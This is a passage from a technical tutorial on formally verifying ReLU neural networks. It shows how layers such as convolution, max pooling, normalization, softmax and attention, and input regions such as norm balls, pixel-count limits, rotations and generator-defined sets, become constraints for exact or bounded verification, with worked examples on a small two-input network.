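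Different patterns can also give the same linear formula. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, although one ReLU is on for positive x and the other for negative x. The procedure still solves a program for each pattern.

### Reaching the verdict without the full list

A verifier can reject many patterns at once. It fixes some ReLUs as active or inactive and gives each remaining one looser linear constraints, which allow every correct value of h and some incorrect ones. If this looser program has no solution, no pattern that shares the fixed choices has one either.

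Take the property "at most 2" for N on the box. In the encoding with yes/no variables, adding up the two upper limits on h gives h ≤ (z + 1)/2 for each ReLU, whatever the value of d. This leads to the bound of 2.5 already mentioned, which does not settle the property. The verifier then splits on the second ReLU:

- With the second ReLU off, h2 = 0. The output is 2·h1, which is at most x1 − x2 + 1, and this is at most 2.
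- With the second ReLU on, h2 = x1 + x2 − 1. The output is at most (x1 − x2 + 1) + (x1 + x2 − 1) = 2x1, which is at most 2.

Two programs prove the property, which no finite number of smaller boxes could do, and the verifier never has to determine whether the first ReLU is on. If it splits on the first ReLU instead, the bound on the "on" side remains 2.5 at (1, 0), so that side needs another split.

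Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, tries to repair violated ReLU constraints first and splits on a ReLU only after five repairs. In their 2017 tests on the collision-avoidance networks, the average depth of nested splits for each property was between 21 and 69, although each network has 300 ReLUs. Splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs often fixed the state of all the others. The solver proved the first property for 41 networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, or about 37,000 per network, and ran out of time on four more. These figures are from an early solver, but they show how many activation patterns a verifier can skip.

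Skipping patterns in this way does not change the verdict. Any solution the solver finds must still satisfy every ReLU constraint exactly, and "unsatisfiable" still means that each of the 2ⁿ patterns has been ruled out, alone or in a group. Katz and colleagues point out that their method becomes full enumeration if it splits on every ReLU as early as possible. Albarghouthi notes that the search algorithm behind many logic solvers also goes through exponentially many cases in the worst case. Because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, no known method avoids this on every query.

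## Convolution, pooling, residual and normalization layers as constraints

The argument from activation patterns requires that a network's input region divide into finitely many flat-sided pieces, with one linear formula on each. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) defines piecewise-linear networks by this condition. It lists fully connected layers, convolutional layers, max pooling and ReLU as meeting the condition, and batch normalization and dropout as preserving it after training. Several parts of the transformer do not meet it.

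Each layer type can be examined separately, because chaining or adding piecewise-linear functions gives another piecewise-linear function.

### Convolution and average pooling

A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position of its input. Albarghouthi illustrates this with four inputs and a kernel that covers two neighbours at a time. If the kernel's weights are 1 and −1, the layer computes:

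y1 = x1 − x2

y2 = x2 − x3

y3 = x3 − x4

The convolution's outputs are weighted sums of its inputs. The equivalent fully connected layer has a matrix of 12 weights, six of which are zero. The weights are fixed numbers in a verification query, so sharing them adds no constraints.

Weight sharing makes the system of equations larger relative to the number of stored weights, because the equations need one term per connection. A 3×3 kernel fits on a 28×28 image in 676 positions, so its nine stored weights produce 676 equations with nine terms each, or 6,084 terms in total. A fully connected layer with the same input and output sizes would need 529,984 terms. If a ReLU follows the convolution, each of the 676 outputs still has its own either-or choice.

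Average pooling replaces each window of values with its mean. For a 2×2 window, the constraint is y = (x1 + x2 + x3 + x4)/4, which is a convolution with all weights equal to 1/4. The constraint is linear, so it needs no case split.

### Max pooling

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window. For a 2×2 window, the output y has to satisfy two conditions:

y ≥ x1, y ≥ x2, y ≥ x3, y ≥ x4

y = x1 or y = x2 or y = x3 or y = x4

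If the window holds 3, 1, 4 and 2, the inequalities alone allow any y ≥ 4 and the equations alone allow y to be any of the four numbers, so only y = 4 satisfies both.

ReLUs can also express the maximum, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Four inputs need a small tree of pairwise comparisons:

max(3, 1) = 1 + ReLU(2) = 3

max(4, 2) = 2 + ReLU(2) = 4

max(3, 4) = 4 + ReLU(−1) = 4

This takes three ReLUs, and a window with k inputs takes k − 1. The count is higher if every layer may read only the layer directly before it, since the value b then has to pass through a ReLU layer unchanged:

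| How b reaches the sum | ReLUs per pair | ReLUs for a 2×2 window |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, as a variable in the equation | 1 | 3 |
| As ReLU(b − l) + l, where l is a lower bound on b (Bunel and colleagues) | 2 | 6 |
| As ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) (Bollig) | 3 | 9 |

Bunel and colleagues had to rewrite maxima using ReLUs because the original Reluplex had no constraint for maxima. The extra ReLU they introduce is always active, so it adds no real case split. But the two extra ReLUs in Bollig's network switch when b crosses zero, although the maximum has no bend there.

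Even the tree with three ReLUs creates more cases than necessary, with eight activation patterns for four possible largest inputs. When the 4 in the window above is largest, the pattern still depends on how the 3 and 1 compare, although this doesn't affect the maximum. Verifiers that support maxima directly can instead split on which input is largest. Marabou does this by adding the differences y − xi as variables that must be at least 0 (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). Choosing xi as the largest input then only requires setting an upper bound of 0 on its difference.

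Bounds on the inputs can remove some or all of the cases in a max-pooling constraint. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, drop every input whose upper bound is no greater than the largest lower bound in the window. Suppose each of the values 3, 1, 4 and 2 may vary by up to 0.5. The third input is then at least 3.5 and the others are at most 3.5, so y = x3. If the values may vary by 0.6, the first input can reach 3.6 while the third can fall to 3.4. Only those two inputs remain, and one ReLU is enough to encode their maximum.

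For mixed-integer solvers, Tjeng and colleagues give each input a variable di that is 0 or 1:

y ≥ xi, y ≤ xi + (Ui − Li)·(1 − di), d1 + … + dk = 1

Li is the lower bound of xi, and Ui is the largest upper bound among the *other* inputs. *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* uses the largest upper bound among all the inputs, including xi. Both systems are exact, but the first can have smaller constants, which give the solver a tighter starting bound, as with L and U for a ReLU. With a variation of 0.6, for example, the constant for the third input is 3.6 − 3.4 = 0.2 in the first system and 4.6 − 3.4 = 1.2 in the second.

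For networks with max pooling, an activation pattern must also record which input is the maximum in each window. Once those positions are fixed, the max-pooling layer is linear. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) derives the matrix for each layer type at a given input. The average-pooling matrix is the same for every input, while the max-pooling matrix changes when the position of a maximum changes.

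### Leaky ReLU, clipping and jumps

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant α instead of replacing them with 0. It has two linear pieces and can be written with a single ReLU: h = α·z + (1 − α)·ReLU(z). For α = 0.1 and z = −2, this gives −0.2.

Clipping z to the range from 0 to M takes two ReLUs, h = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − M). Only three of their four activation patterns can occur, because z cannot be both below 0 and above M.

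Marabou's exact search also handles functions that jump, such as sign and rounding. These need more care at the boundary than ReLU, whose two cases agree at z = 0. If a sign function gives 1 for z ≥ 0 and −1 for z < 0, an encoding that weakens the second case to z ≤ 0 allows both outputs at z = 0, and a verifier may report a violation that the network never produces. Rounding has infinitely many pieces over all real z, so the argument from finitely many cases applies only if z is bounded.

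### Residual connections

A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Adding x1 to the output of the worked example gives

R(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + x1

Only the output equation in the constraint system changes, to y = 2·h1 + h2 + x1. The box still divides into the same four triangles, and the formula for y on each triangle gains the term x1. The largest output is now 3, again at (1, 0).

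The proof that the encoding is exact assumed that each layer takes input only from the layer before it. The last layer of R also takes x1 as input, so the proof needs a small change. Albarghouthi's definition of a network as a graph without loops covers this case. One can order the nodes so that each comes after all its inputs, and then run the induction over nodes instead of layers. Each node's constraints still determine its value from values already fixed.

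Some verifiers accept only networks whose layers form a chain. R can be written as a chain by adding a third hidden neuron, ReLU(x1), which equals x1 because x1 is never negative on the box. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) gives a general algorithm that turns a ReLU network whose branches meet in sums into an equivalent chain of linear and ReLU layers. One step merges two linear layers that take the same input and feed the same sum, by adding their weights.

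### Batch normalization and dropout

Batch normalization rescales each neuron's weighted sum z. During training, it subtracts the mean of z over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. After training, the layer uses a fixed mean m and variance V saved from training. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) writes the result as a linear function of z:

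output = c·z + k, where c = γ/√(V + ε) and k = β − c·m

Training also fixes the numbers γ and β, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If z = a1·x1 + … + am·xm + b, the output is a weighted sum with weights c·ai and bias c·b + k, so the normalization can be merged into the layer before it. For example, the first neuron of N has z = x1 − x2. If m = 1/2, V = 1/4, γ = 1 and β = 0, then ignoring ε, c = 2 and k = −1, and the neuron's new sum is 2x1 − 2x2 − 1.

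The square root can be irrational. For example, a variance of 1/2 would give c = √2, but the results on rational counterexamples assume rational weights. In practice, the software stores a rounded, rational value of c, and the verifier uses that value.

If a ReLU sits between the linear layer and the normalization, the normalization can be merged into the next linear layer instead. *DNNV* (2021) describes a verification tool that merges batch normalization into a preceding convolution or fully connected layer, or converts it into a separate convolution. This helps because many verifiers do not support batch normalization.

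Folding is harder when a linear layer feeds both a normalization and another branch, because changing the layer's weights also changes the other branch's input. *To Fold or Not to Fold* (2022) gives an algorithm that undoes this change by adjusting the linear layers in the other branch, and a condition for when this is possible. The constraint system does not need folding, since output = c·z + k can remain a separate equation.

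This assumes that the network is in inference mode, because in training mode batch normalization makes the output for one input depend on the other examples in the batch. Dropout also requires inference mode, because it switches off random neurons during training and is linear afterwards.

### Layer normalization

Layer normalization uses nearly the same formula as batch normalization, but it computes the mean and variance from the entries of the current input vector (*The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025), so the divisor is a variable.

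Suppose layer normalization is applied to a vector with two entries, a and b, and let t = (a − b)/2. The mean is (a + b)/2 and the variance is t², so the first output before scaling by γ and β is t/√(t² + ε). With ε = 1, which is much larger than in practice, t = 1, 2 and 3 give 0.707, 0.894 and 0.949. The curve flattens gradually and is not straight on any interval, so no finite set of linear pieces reproduces it.

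Polynomial constraints can still describe the layer exactly, in this example with s·s = t·t + 1, s > 0 and s·y = t. Because these constraints multiply variables together, fixing every either-or choice no longer leaves a linear program.

One response is to replace or remove the normalization layers. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried this on models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. His replacement layer, BandNorm, is piecewise-linear, but the models that used it lost the most accuracy, with a prediction loss up to 0.196 above the baseline of 3.134. Removing normalization worked better. He took a trained model with layer normalization, gradually weakened all 25 normalization layers over 5,000 further training steps, and then removed them, which raised the loss by only 0.0087.

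Removing the final normalization also made the proofs simpler. Without it, a class's score is a linear function of the network's last internal vector. If each entry of that vector may change by up to δ, the lead of class i over class j shrinks by at most δ times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. Comparing this number with the lead determines exactly whether class i can lose its lead over class j. With BandNorm, Somani's method returned "unknown" for 64 of 128 inputs on each of two tasks in a retrained small model, because the allowed changes crossed from one linear piece to another and the method followed only one. It found no wrong decisions. A verifier that splits on the pieces of BandNorm could settle the unknown cases.

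A verdict on a changed network does not apply to the original. Somani states this about his own results, which come from a single-author preprint.

The alternative is to keep the layer and bound the curve above and below by straight lines. Between t = 0 and t = 1, the curve t/√(t² + 1) lies below the line t, which is 0.293 too high at t = 1. Splitting the interval at 1/2 and using the tangent at 1/2 for the upper half reduces this excess to 0.098, and more splits reduce it further. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) develops this approach for networks with arbitrary graphs and many kinds of nonlinear function, and gives rules for choosing where to split. In principle, the approach can cover the square root and division in layer normalization.

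Such bounds are sound, and with enough splits they can prove properties that hold with a positive margin. They can fail on a property that holds with zero margin, for the same reason that no finite number of boxes proved the bound of 2 for N. According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou similarly handles piecewise-linear constraints with exact search, but only bounds or approximates sigmoid, tanh, softmax and products of two variables.

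### Dropping a final softmax

Classifiers usually end with a softmax, which turns the logits x1 to xn into probabilities:

pi = exp(xi) / (exp(x1) + … + exp(xn))

Softmax is not piecewise-linear, but many properties can be verified without it. The probabilities all have the same positive denominator, and the exponential is increasing, so pi > pj exactly when the logits satisfy xi > xj. For example, class 1 is the most likely of three exactly when x1 > x2 and x1 > x3, so the verifier can remove the softmax. The same holds for any other property that depends only on the ranking of the classes for a single input.

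It does not hold when comparing different inputs. If one input gives the logits (1, 0) and another gives (2, 3), the first logit rises from 1 to 2, but the probability of the first class falls from 73 to 27 per cent.

A threshold on a probability also depends on more than the ranking. The condition p1 ≥ q, for q strictly between 0 and 1, is equivalent to

exp(x2 − x1) + … + exp(xn − x1) ≤ (1 − q)/q

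With two classes there is only one exponential, and taking logarithms gives the linear condition x1 − x2 ≥ ln(q/(1 − q)). For q = 0.8 the right-hand side is ln 4, about 1.386. This number is irrational, so an encoding with rational coefficients has to round it.

With three classes, the boundary is curved. If x1 = 0 and q = 1/2, the boundary is exp(x2) + exp(x3) = 1. It contains the points where the two exponentials are 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.1 and 0.9. A straight boundary would also contain their midpoint, but there both exponentials are 0.3 and sum to 0.6, which gives class 1 a probability of 62.5 per cent. No finite combination of linear inequalities in the logits describes this condition exactly.

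Linear conditions can still bound it from inside and outside. For three classes and q = 0.8, class 1 reaches the threshold if its logit leads each of the others by at least ln 8, about 2.08, and misses it if its lead over either one is less than ln 4. A verifier can prove the property by showing that both leads are at least ln 8 throughout the region, or refute it by finding an input where either lead is less than ln 4. If it can do neither, the linear conditions don't determine whether the property holds.

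### Where attention multiplies variables

Transformers also use softmax in their inner layers, where the verifier cannot drop it because later layers use the probabilities as numbers. It occurs in attention, the step in which each position of a text collects information from other positions. Position i has a query vector qi, and every position j has a key vector kj and a value vector vj. All three are linear functions of the layer's input. Attention then computes:

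score: sij = qi · kj

weights: (ai1, …, ain) = softmax(si1, …, sin)

output: oi = ai1·v1 + … + ain·vn

The attention score multiplies entries of the query by entries of the key, and both depend on the input. If the query is the single number x1 and the key is x2, the score is x1·x2. Along the line x1 = x2, the score is x1², which is not linear on any interval. The output also contains products of variables, because the attention weights and the values both depend on the input.

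Replacing softmax with sparsemax removes the exponentials. Sparsemax returns the probability vector closest to the scores, and it is piecewise-linear for any number of scores. For two scores, the first weight is (s1 − s2 + 1)/2, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, so scores of 0.5 and 0.1 give weights of 0.7 and 0.3. But as Somani points out, attention with sparsemax still contains both products.

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) encodes a sparsemax transformer as a mixed-integer program and keeps the products as quadratic constraints. The solver looks for the closest misclassified input within a permitted region. The encoding is meant to give an exact answer, but it does not produce the linear programs that make the ReLU case manageable.

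Somani removes the products instead, by replacing selected attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own weights, with fixed rules. These rules choose positions based on which tokens, or units of text, appear where. For a given prompt the weights are then constants, and the output is linear in the values. He used this method to verify a small circuit that chooses the right closing quotation mark on 1,280 listed prompts, checking them one at a time. The proof covers only the rebuilt circuit on those prompts, and Somani reports a solver counterexample outside the list.

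## How the shape of the input region changes the arithmetic

The arithmetic in a verification query depends on the input conditions as well as the network's layers, because both go into the same constraint system. If the input conditions are not linear, fixing every ReLU no longer leaves a linear program. The box [0,1]² adds only linear constraints, a lower and an upper limit for each input. Other queries need other shapes, often because they cover all inputs close to a reference input, such as a particular photograph, and closeness can be measured in several ways.

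Let c be the reference input and r the allowed distance, or radius. Four measures are common:

| Measure | What it limits | Constraints it adds |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest change to any one input | ci − r ≤ xi ≤ ci + r |
| L1 | the sum of the sizes of all changes | ti ≥ xi − ci, ti ≥ ci − xi, t1 + … + td ≤ r |
| L2 | the straight-line distance | (x1 − c1)² + … + (xd − cd)² ≤ r² |
| L0 | the number of changed inputs, at most k | a choice of the k inputs that may change |

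Mathematicians call the set of inputs within radius r of a center c a ball, whatever its shape. For c = (1/2, 1/2) and r = 1/2, the L∞ ball is the box [0,1]². The L2 ball is a disc that touches the four sides of the box, and the L1 ball is a diamond with its corners at the midpoints of those sides.

### Boxes, polytopes and the L1 ball

A box needs two inequalities per input. Pixel values are also limited, usually to between 0 and 1, and *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) clips the box to that range. With a radius of 0.05, a pixel with value 0.02 then ranges from 0 to 0.07.

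A polytope is a region defined by a finite list of linear inequalities, so it can also limit combinations of inputs. If x1 and x2 were two readings of the same quantity, a query might require x1 − x2 ≤ 1/2. This condition lowers the largest output of N on the box from 2 to 1.5, reached at (1, 1/2). Sälzer and Lange allow any such list of inequalities with rational coefficients, and the procedure that solves one linear program per activation pattern works unchanged.

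*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019) defines a zonotope as the set of points x = c + Aλ, where every entry of λ lies between 0 and 1. Using a zonotope as the input region adds one linear equation per input coordinate to the query, along with the bounds on λ.

The L1 ball limits a sum of absolute values, which are not linear. The extra variables t1 to td replace them. In the worked example, the constraints are:

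t1 ≥ x1 − 1/2, t1 ≥ 1/2 − x1

t2 ≥ x2 − 1/2, t2 ≥ 1/2 − x2

t1 + t2 ≤ 1/2

These allow t1 to be larger than |x1 − 1/2|, but the constraints still describe the diamond exactly. If the t's add up to at most 1/2, the absolute values do too, since they are no larger, so x is in the diamond. Conversely, for any x in the diamond, setting each t equal to the corresponding absolute value meets all the constraints.

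Without extra variables, the diamond needs one inequality for each combination of signs in ±(x1 − 1/2) ± (x2 − 1/2) ≤ 1/2. That is four inequalities for two inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for an image with 784 pixels. With extra variables, the same image needs 1,569.

### Three norms, three largest outputs

Let u = x1 − 1/2 and v = x2 − 1/2 be the changes from the centre. Each activation pattern of N has a linear formula in u and v. Because 2·ReLU(z) is the larger of 0 and 2z, N equals the largest of its four formulas at every input. We can therefore maximize each formula over the whole ball, rather than only over its own triangle, and take the largest result.

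Hölder's inequality gives the maximum of a linear expression a·u + b·v over each ball. It is r times the larger of |a| and |b| for L1, r·√(a² + b²) for L2 and r·(|a| + |b|) for L∞. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), verifiers use this inequality to turn linear bounds on a network's output into numbers without a separate optimization. For N it gives:

| Pattern | Formula | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
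| Both on | 3u − v | 1.5 | √10/2 ≈ 1.581 | 2 |
| Only the first on | 2u − 2v | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.414 | 2 |
| Only the second on | u + v | 0.5 | √2/2 ≈ 0.707 | 1 |
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The property "output at most 1.55" therefore holds on the L1 ball and fails on the other two, although all three use the same network, centre and radius.

L1, L2 and L∞ balls with the same centre and radius are nested, so a proof for the L∞ ball also covers the other two. When there are many inputs, an L2 or L1 ball needs a much larger radius to contain the L∞ ball. With 784 inputs, containing an L∞ ball of radius 0.01 takes an L2 ball of radius 0.28 or an L1 ball of radius 7.84.

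### Irrational maximum, rational counterexample

N reaches its maximum on the disc at u = 3/(2√10) and v = −1/(2√10), which corresponds to the point at about (0.974, 0.342). Both coordinates and the maximum itself are irrational, so a solver that works with fractions can only approximate the maximum. On the box and the diamond, the largest output occurs at a rational corner.

A verifier can answer a yes/no query without computing this maximum. For each activation pattern, it can minimize the squared distance to c under the linear constraints and compare the result with r². At the closest point, the constraints that hold with equality and the optimality conditions form a system of linear equations, so rational coefficients give a rational point.

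For "output at least 1.55" with both ReLUs on, the closest point to the disc's center is (0.965, 0.345), at a squared distance of 0.24025. This is below r² = 0.25, so the disc also contains points slightly further out, such as (0.968, 0.344). The output there is 1.56, which is a counterexample to "at most 1.55". A single L2 ball therefore does not require the general theory of polynomial constraints. The same minimization also gives the distance to the nearest violation, which searches for the largest safe radius rely on.

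The quadratic inequality that defines an L2 ball makes the problem harder for solvers built around linear constraints. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* found in preliminary tests that solving was faster with a reformulated L2 constraint than with the constraint written directly. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) reports that methods using linear bounds for each layer give notably loose bounds on L2 balls, and tightens these bounds with semidefinite programming, which can handle quadratic expressions.

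### Changing at most k inputs

An L0 region limits how many inputs change but not by how much, so a changed input may take any value in its range. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this region for images and counts changes to a colour pixel's three values as one change.

Once we choose the k pixels that may change, the region is a box in which the others stay fixed. The whole region is the union of these boxes, one for each set of k pixels. Smaller sets need no boxes of their own, because a pixel that may change can also keep its value. The number of boxes is C(V, k) for V pixels. A 28×28 image has 784 pixels, which gives:

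| Pixels that may change | Sets of pixels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
| 2 | 306,936 |
| 3 | 80,007,984 |
| 5 | about 2.4 × 10¹² |

Yes/no variables avoid writing out the list. Give each input a variable di that is 1 if the input may change and 0 if it may not. For the worked example with k = 1, the constraints are:

1/2 − d1/2 ≤ x1 ≤ 1/2 + d1/2

1/2 − d2/2 ≤ x2 ≤ 1/2 + d2/2

d1 + d2 ≤ 1

The region is a cross made of two line segments through the centre. The largest output on it is 1.5, at (1, 1/2), so the property "the output is at most 1.55" holds.

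This is the same maximum as on the diamond, because N is convex and the corners of the diamond belong to the cross. If a solver first lets d1 and d2 take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints describe exactly the diamond, so this doesn't increase the maximum of N. For other networks, the two maximums can differ. For example, the function x1 − 1/2 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is never positive on the cross, but it equals 0.25 at (0.75, 0.25), which is in the diamond. To prove that it stays below 0.1 on the cross, the solver has to fix the yes/no variables.

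Verifiers can also cover many sets of pixels with one larger box. A covering design is a collection of larger sets, called blocks, in which every set of k pixels lies inside at least one block. For pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8 and k = 2, the blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover all six pairs. If a network's answer stays the same when every pixel in a block varies freely, it also stays the same when only k of those pixels vary. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) builds on this idea.

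A block of more than k pixels lets them all change at once, so a violation inside it may lie outside the original region. Deng and colleagues describe earlier verifiers that split a failing block into smaller ones and pass blocks of exactly k pixels to a mixed-integer solver. Their method keeps the limit of k changes in each subproblem, which gives tighter bounds. It also ends with a mixed-integer solver, so the final verdict is exact if that solver is.

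### Unions of regions

A precondition can join several regions with "or". According to Ladner and colleagues, one query in the yearly competition may cover several boxes. The verifier can check the boxes one at a time, and the property holds only if it holds on every box. With m boxes and n ReLUs, this takes at most m·2ⁿ linear programs.

Replacing the union with one convex region that contains it is sound for proofs but not exact, because a property can hold on the union and fail elsewhere in the region. An example is the union of the two boxes in [0,1]² where 0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.6 and either x2 ≤ 0.1 or x2 ≥ 0.9. The output of N is at least 0.6 on the lower box and at least 0.3 on the upper one, so "output at least 0.3" holds on the union. Any convex region that contains both boxes also contains (1/2, 1/2), where the output is 0, so the property fails on that region.

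A union can also describe the inputs outside a region. An input lies outside [0,1]² if x1 < 0, x1 > 1, x2 < 0 or x2 > 1, so the outside is a union of four unbounded half-planes.

### Unbounded regions

Suppose x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, with no lower limit on x1. The weighted sum x1 − x2 can now be any number up to 1. Solving one linear program per activation pattern still works, because linear programs do not need bounded variables. The four programs have maxima 2, 2, 1 and 0, so the largest output is still 2.

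If x2 has no upper limit either, N(1, t) = t for every t ≥ 1. The program for the pattern with only the second ReLU on then has no maximum, so every property of the form "output at most M" is false.

The encoding with yes/no variables for the ReLUs does not work directly on unbounded input regions, because the weighted sums may have no finite bounds. Sometimes the missing limit can be added without changing the largest output. In the example without a lower limit on x1, both ReLUs are off whenever x1 ≤ 0, so x1 ≥ 0 can be added.

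Sälzer and Lange's result on the length of solutions also gives a general limit on how large a box must be to contain a solution, if one exists. However, the box's sides can be exponentially long, which would make a solver's starting bounds nearly useless.

### Whole-number pixels

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software divides by 255. A region of real numbers therefore contains inputs that no such file can produce. A proof for the whole region covers every stored image in it, but a counterexample may have pixel values that are fractional on the 0 to 255 scale.

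In the worked example, if x1 and x2 must be multiples of 1/4, the largest output on the disc is 1.5, at (1, 1/2). The property "at most 1.55" therefore holds for all permitted inputs, but it fails if x1 and x2 can take any real values in the disc.

To make the query exact, we can add a whole-number variable pi for each pixel, with xi = pi/255 and 0 ≤ pi ≤ 255. Mixed-integer solvers accept this directly. The region then contains finitely many images, but usually far too many to test. One of the competition's benchmarks, described by Ladner and colleagues, allows changes of up to 1/255 to each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image. Each input can take up to three whole-number values, so the region contains up to 3³⁰⁷² images.

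*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a language for verification queries in which every input has a declared number type, such as 32-bit integers. The previous version had no types, so a query could not specify which kind of number was meant. The new language also allows "or" and products of variables in conditions on the inputs, so queries can describe input regions that are unions or L2 balls.

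ReLUs can also restrict inputs to whole numbers. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that turns logic puzzles into verification queries whose inputs must all be 0 or 1. The region lets each input range from 0 to 1, but the network has a second output that is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The query requires this output to be at most 0.

The hat function g can serve as such a test because, on the interval from 0 to 1, it is zero only at the two ends. Each further application of g halves the spacing between zeros, so nine applications give zeros exactly at the multiples of 1/256. Each application takes two ReLUs, so 18 ReLUs per input, together with the limit x ≤ 255/256, restrict 256·x to the whole numbers from 0 to 255.

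### Brightness and rotation

Some regions contain every version of an image c that a transformation can produce. Raising the brightness by b adds b to every pixel, so xi = ci + b, which is linear in the single unknown b because c is fixed. Multiplying every pixel by a contrast factor s as well gives xi = s·ci + b, which is still linear because the unknowns s and b are multiplied only by constants. If the software clips pixel values to between 0 and 1, each pixel needs two more ReLUs.

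For the worked example with −1/2 ≤ b ≤ 1/2, the region is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). There x1 = x2, so the output is ReLU(2b), which is at most 1. The smallest box that contains the diagonal is [0,1]², where the output reaches 2. Keeping b in the query is therefore more precise than giving each pixel its own range.

Rotation is harder. A pixel at position (p, q) from the centre takes its new value from the point (p·cos θ − q·sin θ, p·sin θ + q·cos θ) of the original image. This point usually lies between four pixels, so the software interpolates by taking a weighted average of the four. In the common bilinear method, each weight is the product of a horizontal and a vertical distance.

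For example, when an image is rotated by θ, the pixel one step to the right of the centre takes its value from the point (cos θ, sin θ). If that pixel's original value is 1 and the three other pixels around the point are 0, its new value is cos θ·(1 − sin θ). This is 1 at 0°, about 0.21 at 45° and 0 at 90°, whereas a straight line would give 0.5 at 45°. Treating cos θ and sin θ as two variables whose squares add up to 1 turns the formulas into polynomial constraints, which are decidable but take much more computation to solve than linear ones.

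Most verifiers enclose the rotated images in a simpler region instead, which can contain points that violate a property even when every rotated image satisfies it. For example, rotating the single input (1, 1/2) about the centre by θ moves it along the edge of the disc to (1/2 + cos θ/2, 1/2 + sin θ/2). For angles up to 6° either way, the output is at most 1.544, so the property "at most 1.55" holds. The smallest box around this arc also contains the point (1, 0.448), where the output is 1.552, so the box cannot prove the property. Using two boxes, one for −6° to −4° and one for −4° to 6°, does prove it, because the output is at most 1.549 on the first and 1.535 on the second.

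*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) combines rotations of up to 2° with changes in contrast and brightness on images of handwritten digits. It divides each of the three ranges into 4, 6, 8 or 10 parts, which gives 64, 216, 512 or 1,000 queries per image.

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) describes geometric verifiers from 2019 and 2020 as exceedingly slow, because enclosing the transformed images takes a lot of computation even before the network is analyzed. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses rotated, shifted, scaled and sheared images with piecewise-linear constraints, which existing verifiers accept. The enclosure contains every transformed image and some extra ones, so a property proved for the enclosure holds for all the transformed images, but a counterexample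 needs a separate check that some transformation produces it.

### Putting the region inside the network

If a function G generates the input region by mapping a few parameters p to an input x, G can become part of the network N. The query "is there an x in the region that meets the output condition?" then becomes "is there a p in a box such that N(G(p)) meets it?" Bollig defines the concatenation of two networks as the layers of one followed by the layers of the other, provided the sizes match. If G is a ReLU network, the combined network is too, and the encoding remains exact.

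The brightness example needs only one linear layer, G(b) = (1/2 + b, 1/2 + b). Placing it in front of N gives a network with one input, b, whose input region is the interval from −1/2 to 1/2.

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) inserts layers before the first layer of a classifier to describe changes in hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation. Any verifier for L1, L2 or L∞ balls can then check the combined network. The rotation layer still contains trigonometric functions, so it is not piecewise-linear.

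G can also be a trained generator, a network that produces realistic images from a few numbers. *Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models* (Fijalkow, 2019) proposed this because robustness around a finite set of test images is weak evidence of robustness around other images. *Generate and Verify* (2020) similarly checked a vision network on infinite sets of images generated from parameters with a clear meaning.

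*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied the idea to networks that steer from camera images. The 2026 competition included one such network, which keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Ladner and colleagues list four inputs for the combined network: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. A box over these four numbers replaces a region of image space that nobody could write down by hand.

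Fewer inputs do not always make the query easier, because the generator's own ReLUs add activation patterns. The verdict also covers only images the generator can produce. If it never produces a wet taxiway, a proof does not cover wet taxiways.

Two other benchmarks in the competition use plain boxes in place of more complicated sets of inputs. One covers tiny movements of a camera along or around a single axis. The possible images depend on one parameter, but the query sets separate lower and upper limits on each of 5,376 inputs. A proof for the box covers every image the movement can produce, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces.

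The other benchmark covers reworded sentences. It represents each version of a sentence as 30 numbers, called an embedding, and uses the smallest box around these points. There are only finitely many sentences of a given length, so almost no point in the box is the embedding of one.

A network's output can also define the input region. In a benchmark on the stability of a flying robot's controller, the query covers the states x with c1 < V(x) < c2, where V is a trained function that should decrease as the robot settles. The constraint system includes constraints for both V and the network under test, with the same x as input. If V is a ReLU network, the region may be non-convex and have many pieces, but each activation pattern of V still gives linear inequalities.

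## Negating the output property for robustness, safety and reachability

A property covers every input in a region, but a solver can only find one solution to a set of constraints or show that there is none. The query therefore contains the negation of the postcondition, and the solver searches for an input that breaks the property.

### From "every input" to "some input"

Write P(x) for the precondition and Q(y) for the postcondition. Albarghouthi calls the following formula the verification condition:

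for all x and y: if P(x) and y = N(x), then Q(y)

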